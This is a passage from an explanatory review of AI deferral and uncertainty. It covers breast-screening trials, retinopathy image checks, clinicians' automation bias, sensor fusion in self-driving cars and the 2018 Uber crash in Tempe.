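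PRAIM also simulated what would happen if nobody read the exams tagged normal. Detection would still be 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would be 15.0% lower. This simulation has the same limits as Leibig's.

### MASAI: one reader or two

MASAI is a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The software, Transpara, scores each exam from 1 to 10. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, the makers calibrated it so that about a tenth of exams receive each score. "Calibrated" has a different meaning here from the one used so far, because a score of 10 places an exam among roughly the riskiest tenth but doesn't give the woman's probability of having cancer.

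One radiologist read exams with risk scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologists also saw marks on suspicious areas. Women in the top 1% of risk were to be recalled unless the radiologist saw an obvious false positive. At least one radiologist therefore read every exam, and the risk score determined whether a second one did.

AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and reduced the number of readings by 44.2%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. In the two years after screening, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, according to the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).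 Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93.

The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI strategy "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 is just within that margin. This is good evidence that halving the readers on most exams did not cause a large rise in missed cancers, but weak evidence that AI reduces them, because the interval extends from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Lund University's headline refers to fewer missed cancers, which is correct for the counts, but the statistics don't establish that AI caused the difference.

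Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, so it rises when screening finds more cancers or when there are fewer interval cancers. Most of this rise came from finding more cancers at screening. Based on the detection rates, screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, while there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused symptoms.

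Interval cancers in the AI group also tended to be less dangerous. In that group, 38 were larger than two centimetres or more advanced, compared with 48 in the control group, and 43 were more aggressive subtypes, compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues present these figures as descriptive only. In women with extremely dense breasts, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). That is encouraging because Verboom's model was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts.

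MASAI changed both the number of readers and the marks that some of them saw. The marks could account for much of the higher detection, but the trial cannot separate their effect from that of the routing rule.

A much larger British trial, EDITH, began recruiting at Cambridge University Hospitals in November 2026. It is due to include nearly 700,000 women and will test whether most mammograms need only one specialist, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. A specialist will still see every scan. In one group the software grades mammograms before the specialists read them, and in another it checks the images afterwards, according to NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*

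### AITIC: no human reader for low-risk exams

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, went further and let the software clear exams by itself. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports this paired trial of 31,301 women. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read each exam independently. In the AI strategy, exams that Transpara's risk score classed as low risk counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. The sorting rule did not account for the score's uncertainty.

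The AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3, an increase of 15.2%, but its recall rate was also 14.8% higher. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5% of women. That is about seven more recalls for each extra cancer found. The increase in recalls was too large to meet the trial's test of non-inferiority.

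Leaving exams unread cannot increase detection, so radiologists must have found the extra cancers because the software helped them with the remaining exams. That help probably also led to the extra recalls. A hospital could give radiologists the same help without leaving any exam unread, so its benefit does not by itself justify clearing exams automatically.

Clearance should be judged by how many cancers it misses. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), published by the company that makes Transpara, reports that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. Ten of those 11 had been caught by only one of the two standard readers, which suggests that they were hard to see. The two counts differ by 43, but the detection rates imply that the AI strategy found only about 30 more cancers, so the counts and rates may not use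 the same definition. Both counts also leave out cancers that neither strategy found.

The results also depended on the type of image. With ordinary digital mammograms, the AI strategy increased both detection and recalls. With tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered image, neither changed noticeably, but the workload still fell by 65.5%. For a hospital that mainly wants to save radiologists' time, the tomosynthesis result is arguably better.

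AITIC is the strongest prospective evidence here for letting software clear exams alone, but because it is a paired trial, it cannot show what would happen to interval cancers if no radiologist read those exams. Transpara, the software used in the trial, is also not approved for this use. Its maker, ScreenPoint Medical, states that it is a reading aid and that doctors should not base decisions on its analysis alone.

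### Passing a case to a second sensor

The fallback can also be another test. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, software identified women who might have cancer despite a normal mammogram, and the trial offered some of them magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among high-risk women who had the MRI.

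*Sweden: MRI cuts late breast cancer detection risk from 26 to 5* (UA.News, 2026) describes a trial in which software scored 59,810 women with normal mammograms and classed 4,555 (7.6%) as high risk. Researchers randomised 1,315 of these high-risk women to an offer of MRI or to ordinary screening and followed them for 27 months. They counted a detection as late if the cancer appeared between screening rounds, was invasive and larger than 15 millimetres, or had reached the lymph nodes. There were 26 late detections per 1,000 women in the ordinary screening group and 5 per 1,000 in the group offered MRI. If the groups were about the same size, those rates represent roughly 17 women and 3 women, which are too few to estimate the size of the benefit precisely.

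The rule used a score that estimated a woman's risk of having a serious cancer that her mammogram did not show, which is close to the probability that the answer "normal" is wrong. Most screening scores instead estimate whether the image shows cancer. The rule's score ranked women well, and among those with low scores, who received no extra imaging, fewer than 3 per 1,000 had a late detection.

The choice of fallback was just as important. MRI adds information that the mammogram does not contain, whereas another radiologist would have looked at the same image. The trial did not test whether the software chooses women for MRI better than a simpler rule would, such as offering MRI to all women with very dense breasts. The researchers also say that longer follow-up is needed to measure the cost and the effect on deaths. The software is still a research tool and is not approved for clinical use.

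### Images that the software cannot read

Some systems defer because the image is too poor to interpret. This is common in screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness in people with diabetes. A nurse or technician photographs the retina, and the software checks the photograph's quality before looking for disease. If the quality is too low, it reports the image as ungradable. This check is separate from assessing the risk of disease or the model's uncertainty about the diagnosis.

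*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examined one of Google's early systems in 11 clinics in Thailand. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of the 1,838 images nurses ran through it, or 21%. Few clinics had a room dark enough for patients' pupils to open fully, so many photographs came out blurred or partly dark. Some nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images they thought were clear enough to judge. Patients with ungradable images had to see a specialist, often at another clinic on another day. The strict quality check protected patients from unreliable results, but people who might not have needed a referral had to make the extra visit.

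Later devices try to fix unusable images while the patient is still in the room. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first autonomous system for this disease, IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), in 2018. It prompts the operator to retake poor photographs. If that fails, staff widen the pupils with eye drops and try again, and they refer patients to a specialist for poor image quality only if there is still no usable image. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues report that the system gave a result for 96.1% of the participants whose disease status experts had been able to establish. This figure counts patients after retakes, whereas the Thai figure counts images, so the two aren't directly comparable. But it suggests that many rejected images only need to be retaken, which costs far less than a specialist's time.

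Breast screening has a similar problem. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a study in Aberdeen in which the software did not read 1,260 exams, 10.4% of those it could have assessed, because they met its exclusion criteria. Another 4,992 exams never reached the software because of an error in an old computer system. A hospital that plans its staffing assuming AI will handle its full share of exams could then be short of radiologists.

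### Risk scores have most of the evidence

All the prospective breast-screening results come from risk scores, and none of the routing rules needed calibrated probabilities. MASAI's rule used only the order of the scores. Leibig's team and the PRAIM researchers set their cut-offs by checking how the software performed on past exams, which works even if the scores are badly calibrated. CoDoC learns its boundaries from past cases in a similar way. These rules do need a good ranking, and cut-offs that remain suitable when the patients or machines change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the threshold for Google's mammography system needed resetting when the system moved from old records to live clinics.

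Verboom's replay is the direct evidence for an uncertainty measure. It shows that entropy can pick out the exams that a model reads well, which is a form of ranking, but it does not test calibration. The team chose the entropy threshold from past results, so the rule would have worked equally well if the stated probabilities had been consistently wrong. ScreenTrustMRI provides some indirect support because its score estimated the chance that a normal result was wrong, but its researchers also needed to know only which women were at highest risk.

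A direct test would use one model and defer the same share of exams under two rules, one based on the model's risk score and the other on its uncertainty. Researchers could start cheaply with old records, but showing a difference in interval cancers would be much harder. With almost 106,000 women, MASAI could not establish whether AI-supported screening reduced interval cancers compared with standard reading, and the difference between two versions of AI-supported screening would probably be smaller.

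## How clinicians act when the model defers

Most of the simulations described so far depend on the assumption that a clinician who learns that a model has abstained will decide as if the model did not exist. When CoDoC or Leibig's scheme passed a case to a clinician, the researchers looked up what clinicians had decided about it years earlier, with no model involved. If the assumption is wrong, the accuracy they calculated for the combined system is wrong too.

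### A test with 259 clinicians

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read 45 cases of real patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe shortness of breath. It has three common causes, each with a standard treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient can have any combination of the three, or none, so every case involves three decisions. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the correct diagnoses.

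Each clinician worked through nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, a model scored the likelihood of each disease from 0 to 100. A random draw assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores. Before starting, they had to confirm that a deferral meant the patient might or might not have the disease, and that they should make their own assessment.

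The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, which no real system could do. They withheld 28 of the 135 predictions, and only about one in ten of those was right. Choosing this way separates how clinicians react to a deferral from how good the deferral rule is. It also makes showing the withheld predictions look more dangerous than it usually would be, because a real rule would withhold many correct predictions along with the wrong ones.

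The table shows the clinicians' treatment decisions on those 28 predictions.

| What the clinician saw | Accuracy | False negatives (needed treatment not given) | False positives (needless treatment given) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Mostly wrong predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A deferral message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought needless treatment back to its normal level but did not reduce missed treatment. Clinicians working alone omitted 31 of every 100 treatments that patients needed, while those who saw a deferral omitted 42. The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in false negatives was statistically significant. Jabbour and her colleagues note that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in respiratory failure.

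This affects the cost rule, in which h is the human's chance of being right. A hospital that estimated h from old records would use 0.62 for these decisions. If h were actually only 0.55 when clinicians knew the model had abstained, the hospital would defer too often.

The cases without AI always came first, and no group did all nine cases without it. Fatigue could therefore explain part of the rise in false negatives, which was almost the same in both groups.

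### Why a deferral might lead to undertreatment

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither. Clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed that a deferral didn't mean this. They may also have shown availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely when it comes to mind easily. If the screen shows a score of 85 for pneumonia and no score for heart failure, a clinician may settle on pneumonia and give heart failure too little thought.

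Experience with AI may help clinicians when the model defers. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, false negatives rose from 30% without AI to 43% with deferral. Among the 78 who had used one, false negatives rose only from 35% to 37%, and accuracy was 61% in both conditions. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be male and to be physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference between the groups. Longer medical training does not seem to be the reason, because false negatives rose by 11 percentage points among physicians and by 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

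The clinicians were also answering an online survey of about 20 minutes. They had no patient to examine, faced no consequences, and were new to the tool. Real pressure or proper training might change how they respond to a deferral.

### A wildlife task in which deferral helped

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) found in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* that a deferral message improved people's decisions. They asked 198 members of the public whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs without knowing that a model had deferred on all of them. A quarter of the photographs came with no message, a quarter with a note that the model had deferred, a quarter with the model's prediction and a quarter with both.

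Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with the deferral note alone. The researchers suspect that people concentrated harder because they took the note as a sign that the photograph was difficult.

Several differences between the two experiments could explain their different results. The wildlife task had only one question, so a deferral left the participant with no other output from the model. Jabbour's clinicians still saw scores for the other diseases, which could draw their attention away from the deferred one. Extra effort may also help more when someone is searching a photograph for a half-hidden animal than when all the facts are already on the page. Reading a mammogram also involves searching an image for something hard to see, but neither experiment included mammograms.

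The comparisons also differed. Bondi's participants knew throughout that a model was involved, so the experiment measured the effect of the note, not the effect of adding a model to the work. Only Jabbour's experiment directly tests the assumption behind the simulations. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result would hold for other data, other uses of AI or people with more expertise.

### When the model is wrong and does not defer

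If a model is confident and wrong, its answer looks like any other, and automation bias can lead the clinician to accept it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

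| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap includes both the benefit of good suggestions and the harm of bad ones, so it is larger than the harm alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the error rate was far higher than in clinical use, and concludes that the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in practice.

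Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used a real AI product. Ten readers from the English and wider NHS screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 exams without the AI and again six weeks later with it, while cameras tracked their eyes. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the exams. On those exams, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it, which is about ten of the 14 cancers found without it and five or six with it.

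With the software, the readers' eyes also settled on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. That 6% drop seems too small to explain why they missed almost half the cancers they had found unaided. Some readers may have looked at the right spot and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

The readers handled false alarms much better. On 14 exams of healthy women that the software had wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The software shows a suspicion score with each mark, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives an example in which the scores were only 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on this healthy woman's exam without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them.

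Experienced readers can check a false mark, but they get no such prompt when the software misses a lesion. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false marks cut the share of brain scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Taib's readers were also experienced, but they missed many of the cancers that the software hadn't marked. The researchers had deliberately filled the test set with the software's mistakes, so such misses should be much rarer in ordinary screening. MASAI found no large rise in interval cancers with AI support.

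People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment where the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first reading from AI than one from a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower when AI read first (80.8% versus 85.0%) because the software raised more false alarms.

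Training in AI does not stop a model's wrong suggestions from misleading physicians. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

### Learning to correct a displayed confidence score

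Showing the model's confidence with every answer might help clinicians discount the doubtful ones, but only if they interpret the number correctly. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to adjust for a misleading score in *Learning to Trust*. In each of 50 rounds, 200 participants briefly saw coloured dots, then an AI's judgement of which colour was most common and its confidence. They guessed whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours were equally common, so only the confidence score could help. The AI was right half the time.

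| What the confidence score meant | Correct guesses, first ten rounds | Correct guesses, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 50% meant an even chance of being right | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident: 75% meant an even chance | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident: 25% meant an even chance | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed: higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct scores that were too high or too low, but 44% of those with the reversed score failed to learn the pattern. Li and Steyvers describe the learning with the equation

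log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)),

where c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the chance of being right that the participant gives it. The number b represents general trust in the AI, and w represents how strongly the participant's judgement follows the stated confidence. After each round, the equation's two numbers shift in proportion to how far v was from the outcome. With the overconfident AI, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 on average, while w rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. These values imply that participants first took a stated confidence of 67% to mean about a 73% chance of being right, and by the end took it to mean about an even chance.

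Clinicians would find it hard to learn to correct for a model's miscalibrated confidence. A radiologist may wait years to discover that a "normal" result was wrong, and a model that is right 99% of the time makes only one mistake to learn from in every 100 cases. Engineers can often correct the miscalibration by adjusting a single temperature parameter, so it makes little sense to leave the correction to clinicians.

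Even a well-calibrated score may not improve clinicians' decisions. Nalisnick and colleagues cite work by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people tended to do better with skewed confidence scores, and work by Cao and colleagues in which displaying confidence helped equally whether or not it was calibrated. One explanation is that the person has information the model lacks. Suppose a model reports a 70% chance of pneumonia for each of 200 patients. Among the 100 whose doctors already suspect pneumonia, 90 have it, and among the other 100, 50 do. The score is calibrated overall, but it is too low for the first group and too high for the second. To be more useful, it would have to be calibrated separately for different levels of the doctor's own confidence.

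### Whether to add a provisional answer or a reason

A system that defers could still show its prediction. In the wildlife experiment, this cancelled most of the benefit of the deferral note. Participants were about 59% accurate when they saw both, compared with 61.9% when they saw only the note. Showing the prediction without the note raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on photographs the model had classified correctly, but lowered it by 8.7 points on those it had misclassified. Even without seeing its prediction, participants tended to agree with the model when it was right, so correct predictions had less room to help.

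This result was partly due to the study's design, because the researchers had chosen photographs on which the model was right exactly half the time, no better than chance. A provisional answer could be more useful if the model was still fairly accurate on the cases it deferred. It is probably safer for clinicians to record their own judgement before they see that answer, much as PRAIM's safety net showed an alert only after radiologists had read the exam.

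The evidence on giving reasons comes from systems that explain their answers rather than their decisions to defer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment with deliberately manipulated cases. Heatmaps showing which image areas had influenced the model cut the rate of automation bias among junior radiologists from 41.7% to 20.0%, but about one in six manipulated cases still misled senior radiologists. Sánchez cautions that explanations produced after a prediction only approximate how the model reached it, and can increase trust without helping people spot mistakes.

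A reason for deferring could be simpler and more practical. If the image is blurred, a technician can take another. If the image is unlike the training data, the clinician has grounds to distrust the model's other scores for that patient. Jabbour's results also suggest reminding clinicians, beside each withheld score, that the disease is still possible, although the researchers did not test this.

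### Reading only the hard cases

Deferral also changes the mix of cases clinicians see, which can shift their judgement. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists double-read 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, without being told the proportion. The table compares their results with the original screening decisions on the same exams.

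| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Cancer-rich list, no AI | 81% | 67% |
| Cancer-rich list, with AI | 75% | 86% |

The researchers think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more likely to flag an exam. The lack of earlier images and of real consequences may have contributed. AI support then moved their decisions back towards the software's balance of sensitivity and specificity. With this support, they found 16 cancers they had previously missed, but missed 39 they had previously found.

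A real deferral list would contain far fewer cancers. Wolfe, a Harvard professor quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), calculates that removing half of all exams from a North American programme would at most double the share of remaining exams with cancer, from 0.4% to 0.8%. He adds that readers miss a larger share of cancers when the disease is rarer, so a somewhat higher rate might help them. Verboom's uncertainty rule would hardly change the rate, because cancer was about as common among the exams her model decided as among those it deferred.

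### Whether skills fade

The main evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Sánchez reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the three months afterwards. The American College of Gastroenterology (2025) points to a possible mechanism, citing a study in which viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on. But the Polish study was not randomised, and the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods.

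Other studies found no such decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed endoscopists for three years at one centre where half of the examination rooms had the software, and their detection rate without it stayed steady. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) studied six endoscopists, and those who had trained with AI performed better in their later colonoscopies. A 2026 review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, describes the evidence on deskilling as inconsistent.

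All these endoscopists still examined the whole bowel themselves. A deferral rule that clears exams without a human reader gives clinicians no practice on those exams, and a trainee who never reads easy exams may not learn the normal range. A screening programme could reduce this risk by sending readers a random sample of the exams the model would have cleared. This would also help the programme estimate how often the model's confident answers are wrong.

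## What a self-driving car does when its perception is uncertain

Before it involves a human, a self-driving car can respond to uncertainty by slowing down, leaving more space, relying on a different sensor or pulling over. To choose between these, the software that plans the car's path needs a measure of how uncertain the perception software's output is, but much of that information can be lost before reaching it.

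### From sensor to planner

Suppose a pedestrian is standing beside an unlit road, 50 metres ahead of the car. A camera records an image, and a detector network draws a box around her and labels it with a class and a confidence, such as "pedestrian, 0.55". A single camera doesn't measure distance directly, so the software estimates it from cues such as the size of the box. Radar sends out radio waves and calculates distance from how long the echo takes to return. It also measures how fast an object is approaching, but gives only a rough idea of its shape. Lidar times reflected laser pulses, which gives a detailed three-dimensional outline.

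The software then groups detections of the same object into a track, a running record of the object's class, position and speed. It predicts where the object has moved between measurements and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. In many designs, the track also includes an estimate of its error, which grows while no sensor detects the object. Another program uses the track to forecast the pedestrian's path, and the planner chooses the car's path and speed.

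Each of these steps can discard information about confidence. A detector usually deletes every box whose confidence is below a threshold, so with a threshold of 0.6 the planner never receives the pedestrian's box. If the software passes on only the most likely class, "52% bicycle, 48% pedestrian" becomes "bicycle". If it passes on only the most likely path, the planner treats a person with a 60% chance of staying on the pavement as certain to stay there.

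### How an overconfident sensor defeats its backup

Sensor fusion, the combining of measurements from several sensors, depends on how accurate each sensor claims to be. The standard method weights each measurement by 1 divided by its variance, which is the square of its typical error. For two distances d₁ and d₂ with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the combined distance is

d = (d₁/σ₁² + d₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

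Suppose the camera estimates a distance of 40 metres with an error of 4 metres, and the radar measures 50 metres with an error of 1 metre. The camera's weight is 1/16 and the radar's is 1, so the combined estimate is (2.5 + 50) / 1.0625, or about 49.4 metres. Its error is 0.97 metres, slightly smaller than the radar's alone.

Now suppose the camera reports an error of 0.5 metres when its real error is still 4 metres. Its weight rises to 4, and the combined estimate becomes (160 + 50) / 5 = 42 metres. The software calculates an error of 0.45 metres for this estimate, but the real error is about 3.2 metres. That is about three times the error of the radar alone, even though the radar was working perfectly.

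In this example the mistake makes the car brake early. If the camera had estimated 60 metres, the combined estimate would have been 58, and the car would have planned to stop 8 metres too late.

The software can catch some of these mistakes by checking whether the sensors disagree more than their stated errors allow. With errors of 4 metres and 1 metre, the two distances would typically differ by about 4 metres, so a gap of 10 metres is unusual but possible. With stated errors of 0.5 metres and 1 metre, the typical difference is 1.1 metres and a gap of 10 metres is almost impossible. The check can't show which sensor is wrong or whether the two measured different objects, but a third sensor could.

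The formula also assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. Thick fog can impair a camera and a lidar at the same time, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### Detectors in fog, rain and darkness

A camera's claimed accuracy is often measured on data collected in good conditions. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 images taken on clear days and tested them, without adjustment, in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They measured accuracy with a standard score that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections.

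| Detector | ECE, clear day | ECE, fog | ECE, rain | ECE, night | Fall in accuracy at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.256 | 50% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.579 | 63% |

The three YOLO detectors had a slightly lower calibration error at night than on clear days, but their accuracy fell by more than half. YOLO11m found 55% of the labelled people by day and 36% at night. The calibration error did not include the missed people, and a planner that checked only the confidence of the boxes would have received little signal to slow down.

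The falls in accuracy are less certain than they look. The score gives equal weight to cars, buses, trucks and people, but the night images contained only 22 trucks and 57 buses. YOLO11m's accuracy fell by 22% for cars and 35% for people. The clear and bad-weather images also came from different datasets, so they differed in more than weather.

Lowering the threshold recovers some of the missed objects but adds false alarms. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* measured this effect with a detector trained on everyday photographs, using a conformal method to choose a threshold intended to miss no more than 20% of objects. A threshold set on clear days missed 28 to 36% at night. Thresholds set separately for night-time conditions met the target but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Software that processes the detections afterwards can remove false alarms that appear in only one image,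 but with so many, some are likely to persist.

On a second dataset, which covered fog, rain, snow and sandstorms, using a separate threshold for each weather condition met the target with only 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image, while a single threshold for all conditions missed 25% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds require the car to identify the weather, and the researchers tried to recognise fog from the camera images but failed. Even at its lowest setting, the detector drew no box for 11 to 18% of objects, so no threshold could have caught them.

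The researchers propose a rule that prices the two kinds of error directly. If a maker would accept λ false alarms to avoid one miss, the car should keep every box whose probability of being a real object is at least

1 / (1 + λ).

With λ = 10, the cut-off is 9.1%. The probabilities came from a second model, which was almost perfectly calibrated on ordinary driving images. But in fog, 17% of the boxes with probabilities near the cut-off contained real objects, so the rule would discard some objects that it should keep. Underconfidence is more dangerous than overconfidence here, because a box with a probability below the cut-off never reaches the planner.

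### Slowing down, keeping clear and stopping

The mildest response to poor perception is to slow down enough to stop within the distance at which the car can reliably detect an obstacle. Suppose a car takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If it can detect a pedestrian at 100 metres, it can safely drive at up to about 105 km/h. If fog cuts that distance to 40 metres, the limit falls to about 64 km/h. Slowing down works even for objects the car has not yet detected, as long as it detects that its range has shrunk.

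The car can also widen the margin around an object it has detected. Conformal prediction can set the extra width from the errors in past forecasts of pedestrians' positions. If 95% of forecasts two seconds ahead were off by 1.2 metres or less, the planner adds 1.2 metres to its usual clearance.

*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) applies this idea to a machine's own movements. It measures how far real paths stray from those a simplified model predicts, and tightens the planner's safety limits by a bound on that difference. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) plans around moving obstacles, looking for the fastest route that meets a chosen level of confidence. Both are general motion-planning methods, and their assumptions may not hold in traffic. Pedestrians react to an approaching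 car, so the car's plan can change the behaviour that the bound was meant to cover. The bound also does not protect a pedestrian the detector has missed.

Wider margins can also leave the planner without a path. A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.75 metres on either side, so it can't add 1.2 metres of clearance without leaving the lane. It then has to slow down or wait.

If one sensor is degraded, the car can rely more on another. In the fusion example, raising the camera's error estimate when the sun shines into the lens shifts weight to the radar. If the remaining sensors are not good enough, the car has left the conditions it was designed for and has to stop driving itself. A car with a driver issues a takeover request, and a driverless car may request advice from remote staff. If nobody takes over, the last resort is a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling onto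 the shoulder or stopping in the lane.

Stopping in a lane can itself cause a crash. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases from October 2025 in which a Tesla stood still in a live motorway lane with driver assistance switched on. In Florida, a lorry hit the Tesla and pushed it into a second lorry. In Arizona, a pickup truck hit the Tesla from behind. Both Tesla drivers died. Tesla removed the description of events from the public versions of its crash reports, so it is unclear why the cars stopped, and nothing shows that either was performing a minimal risk manoeuvre. But a stationary car in fast traffic is dangerous whatever made it stop. A carmaker therefore has to weigh the risk of stopping immediately against the risk of continuing slowly with poor perception, perhaps as far as the next exit.

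### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was night, and there was no pedestrian crossing there. The car had lidar, radar and cameras, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the system did.

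| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the system predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detects her, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicts that she will stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Predicts that she will stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two predictions |
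| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicts that she will stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Finds her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Finds her fully in the car's path and starts a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing. This failure alone need not have been fatal, since the system detected an object in time for the car to stop. When it classified her as a vehicle 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the point of collision and could have stopped in about 42 metres within the braking limits Uber had set.

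The system failed to use that time because it discarded an object's previous positions whenever it changed the classification. Several seconds of measurements would have shown her moving steadily across the road. Instead, after each new label, the system treated her as a new object and assumed she was stationary or following the lane. The changing labels were a sign of doubt, and a planner could have responded by slowing down, but the system treated each label as certain.

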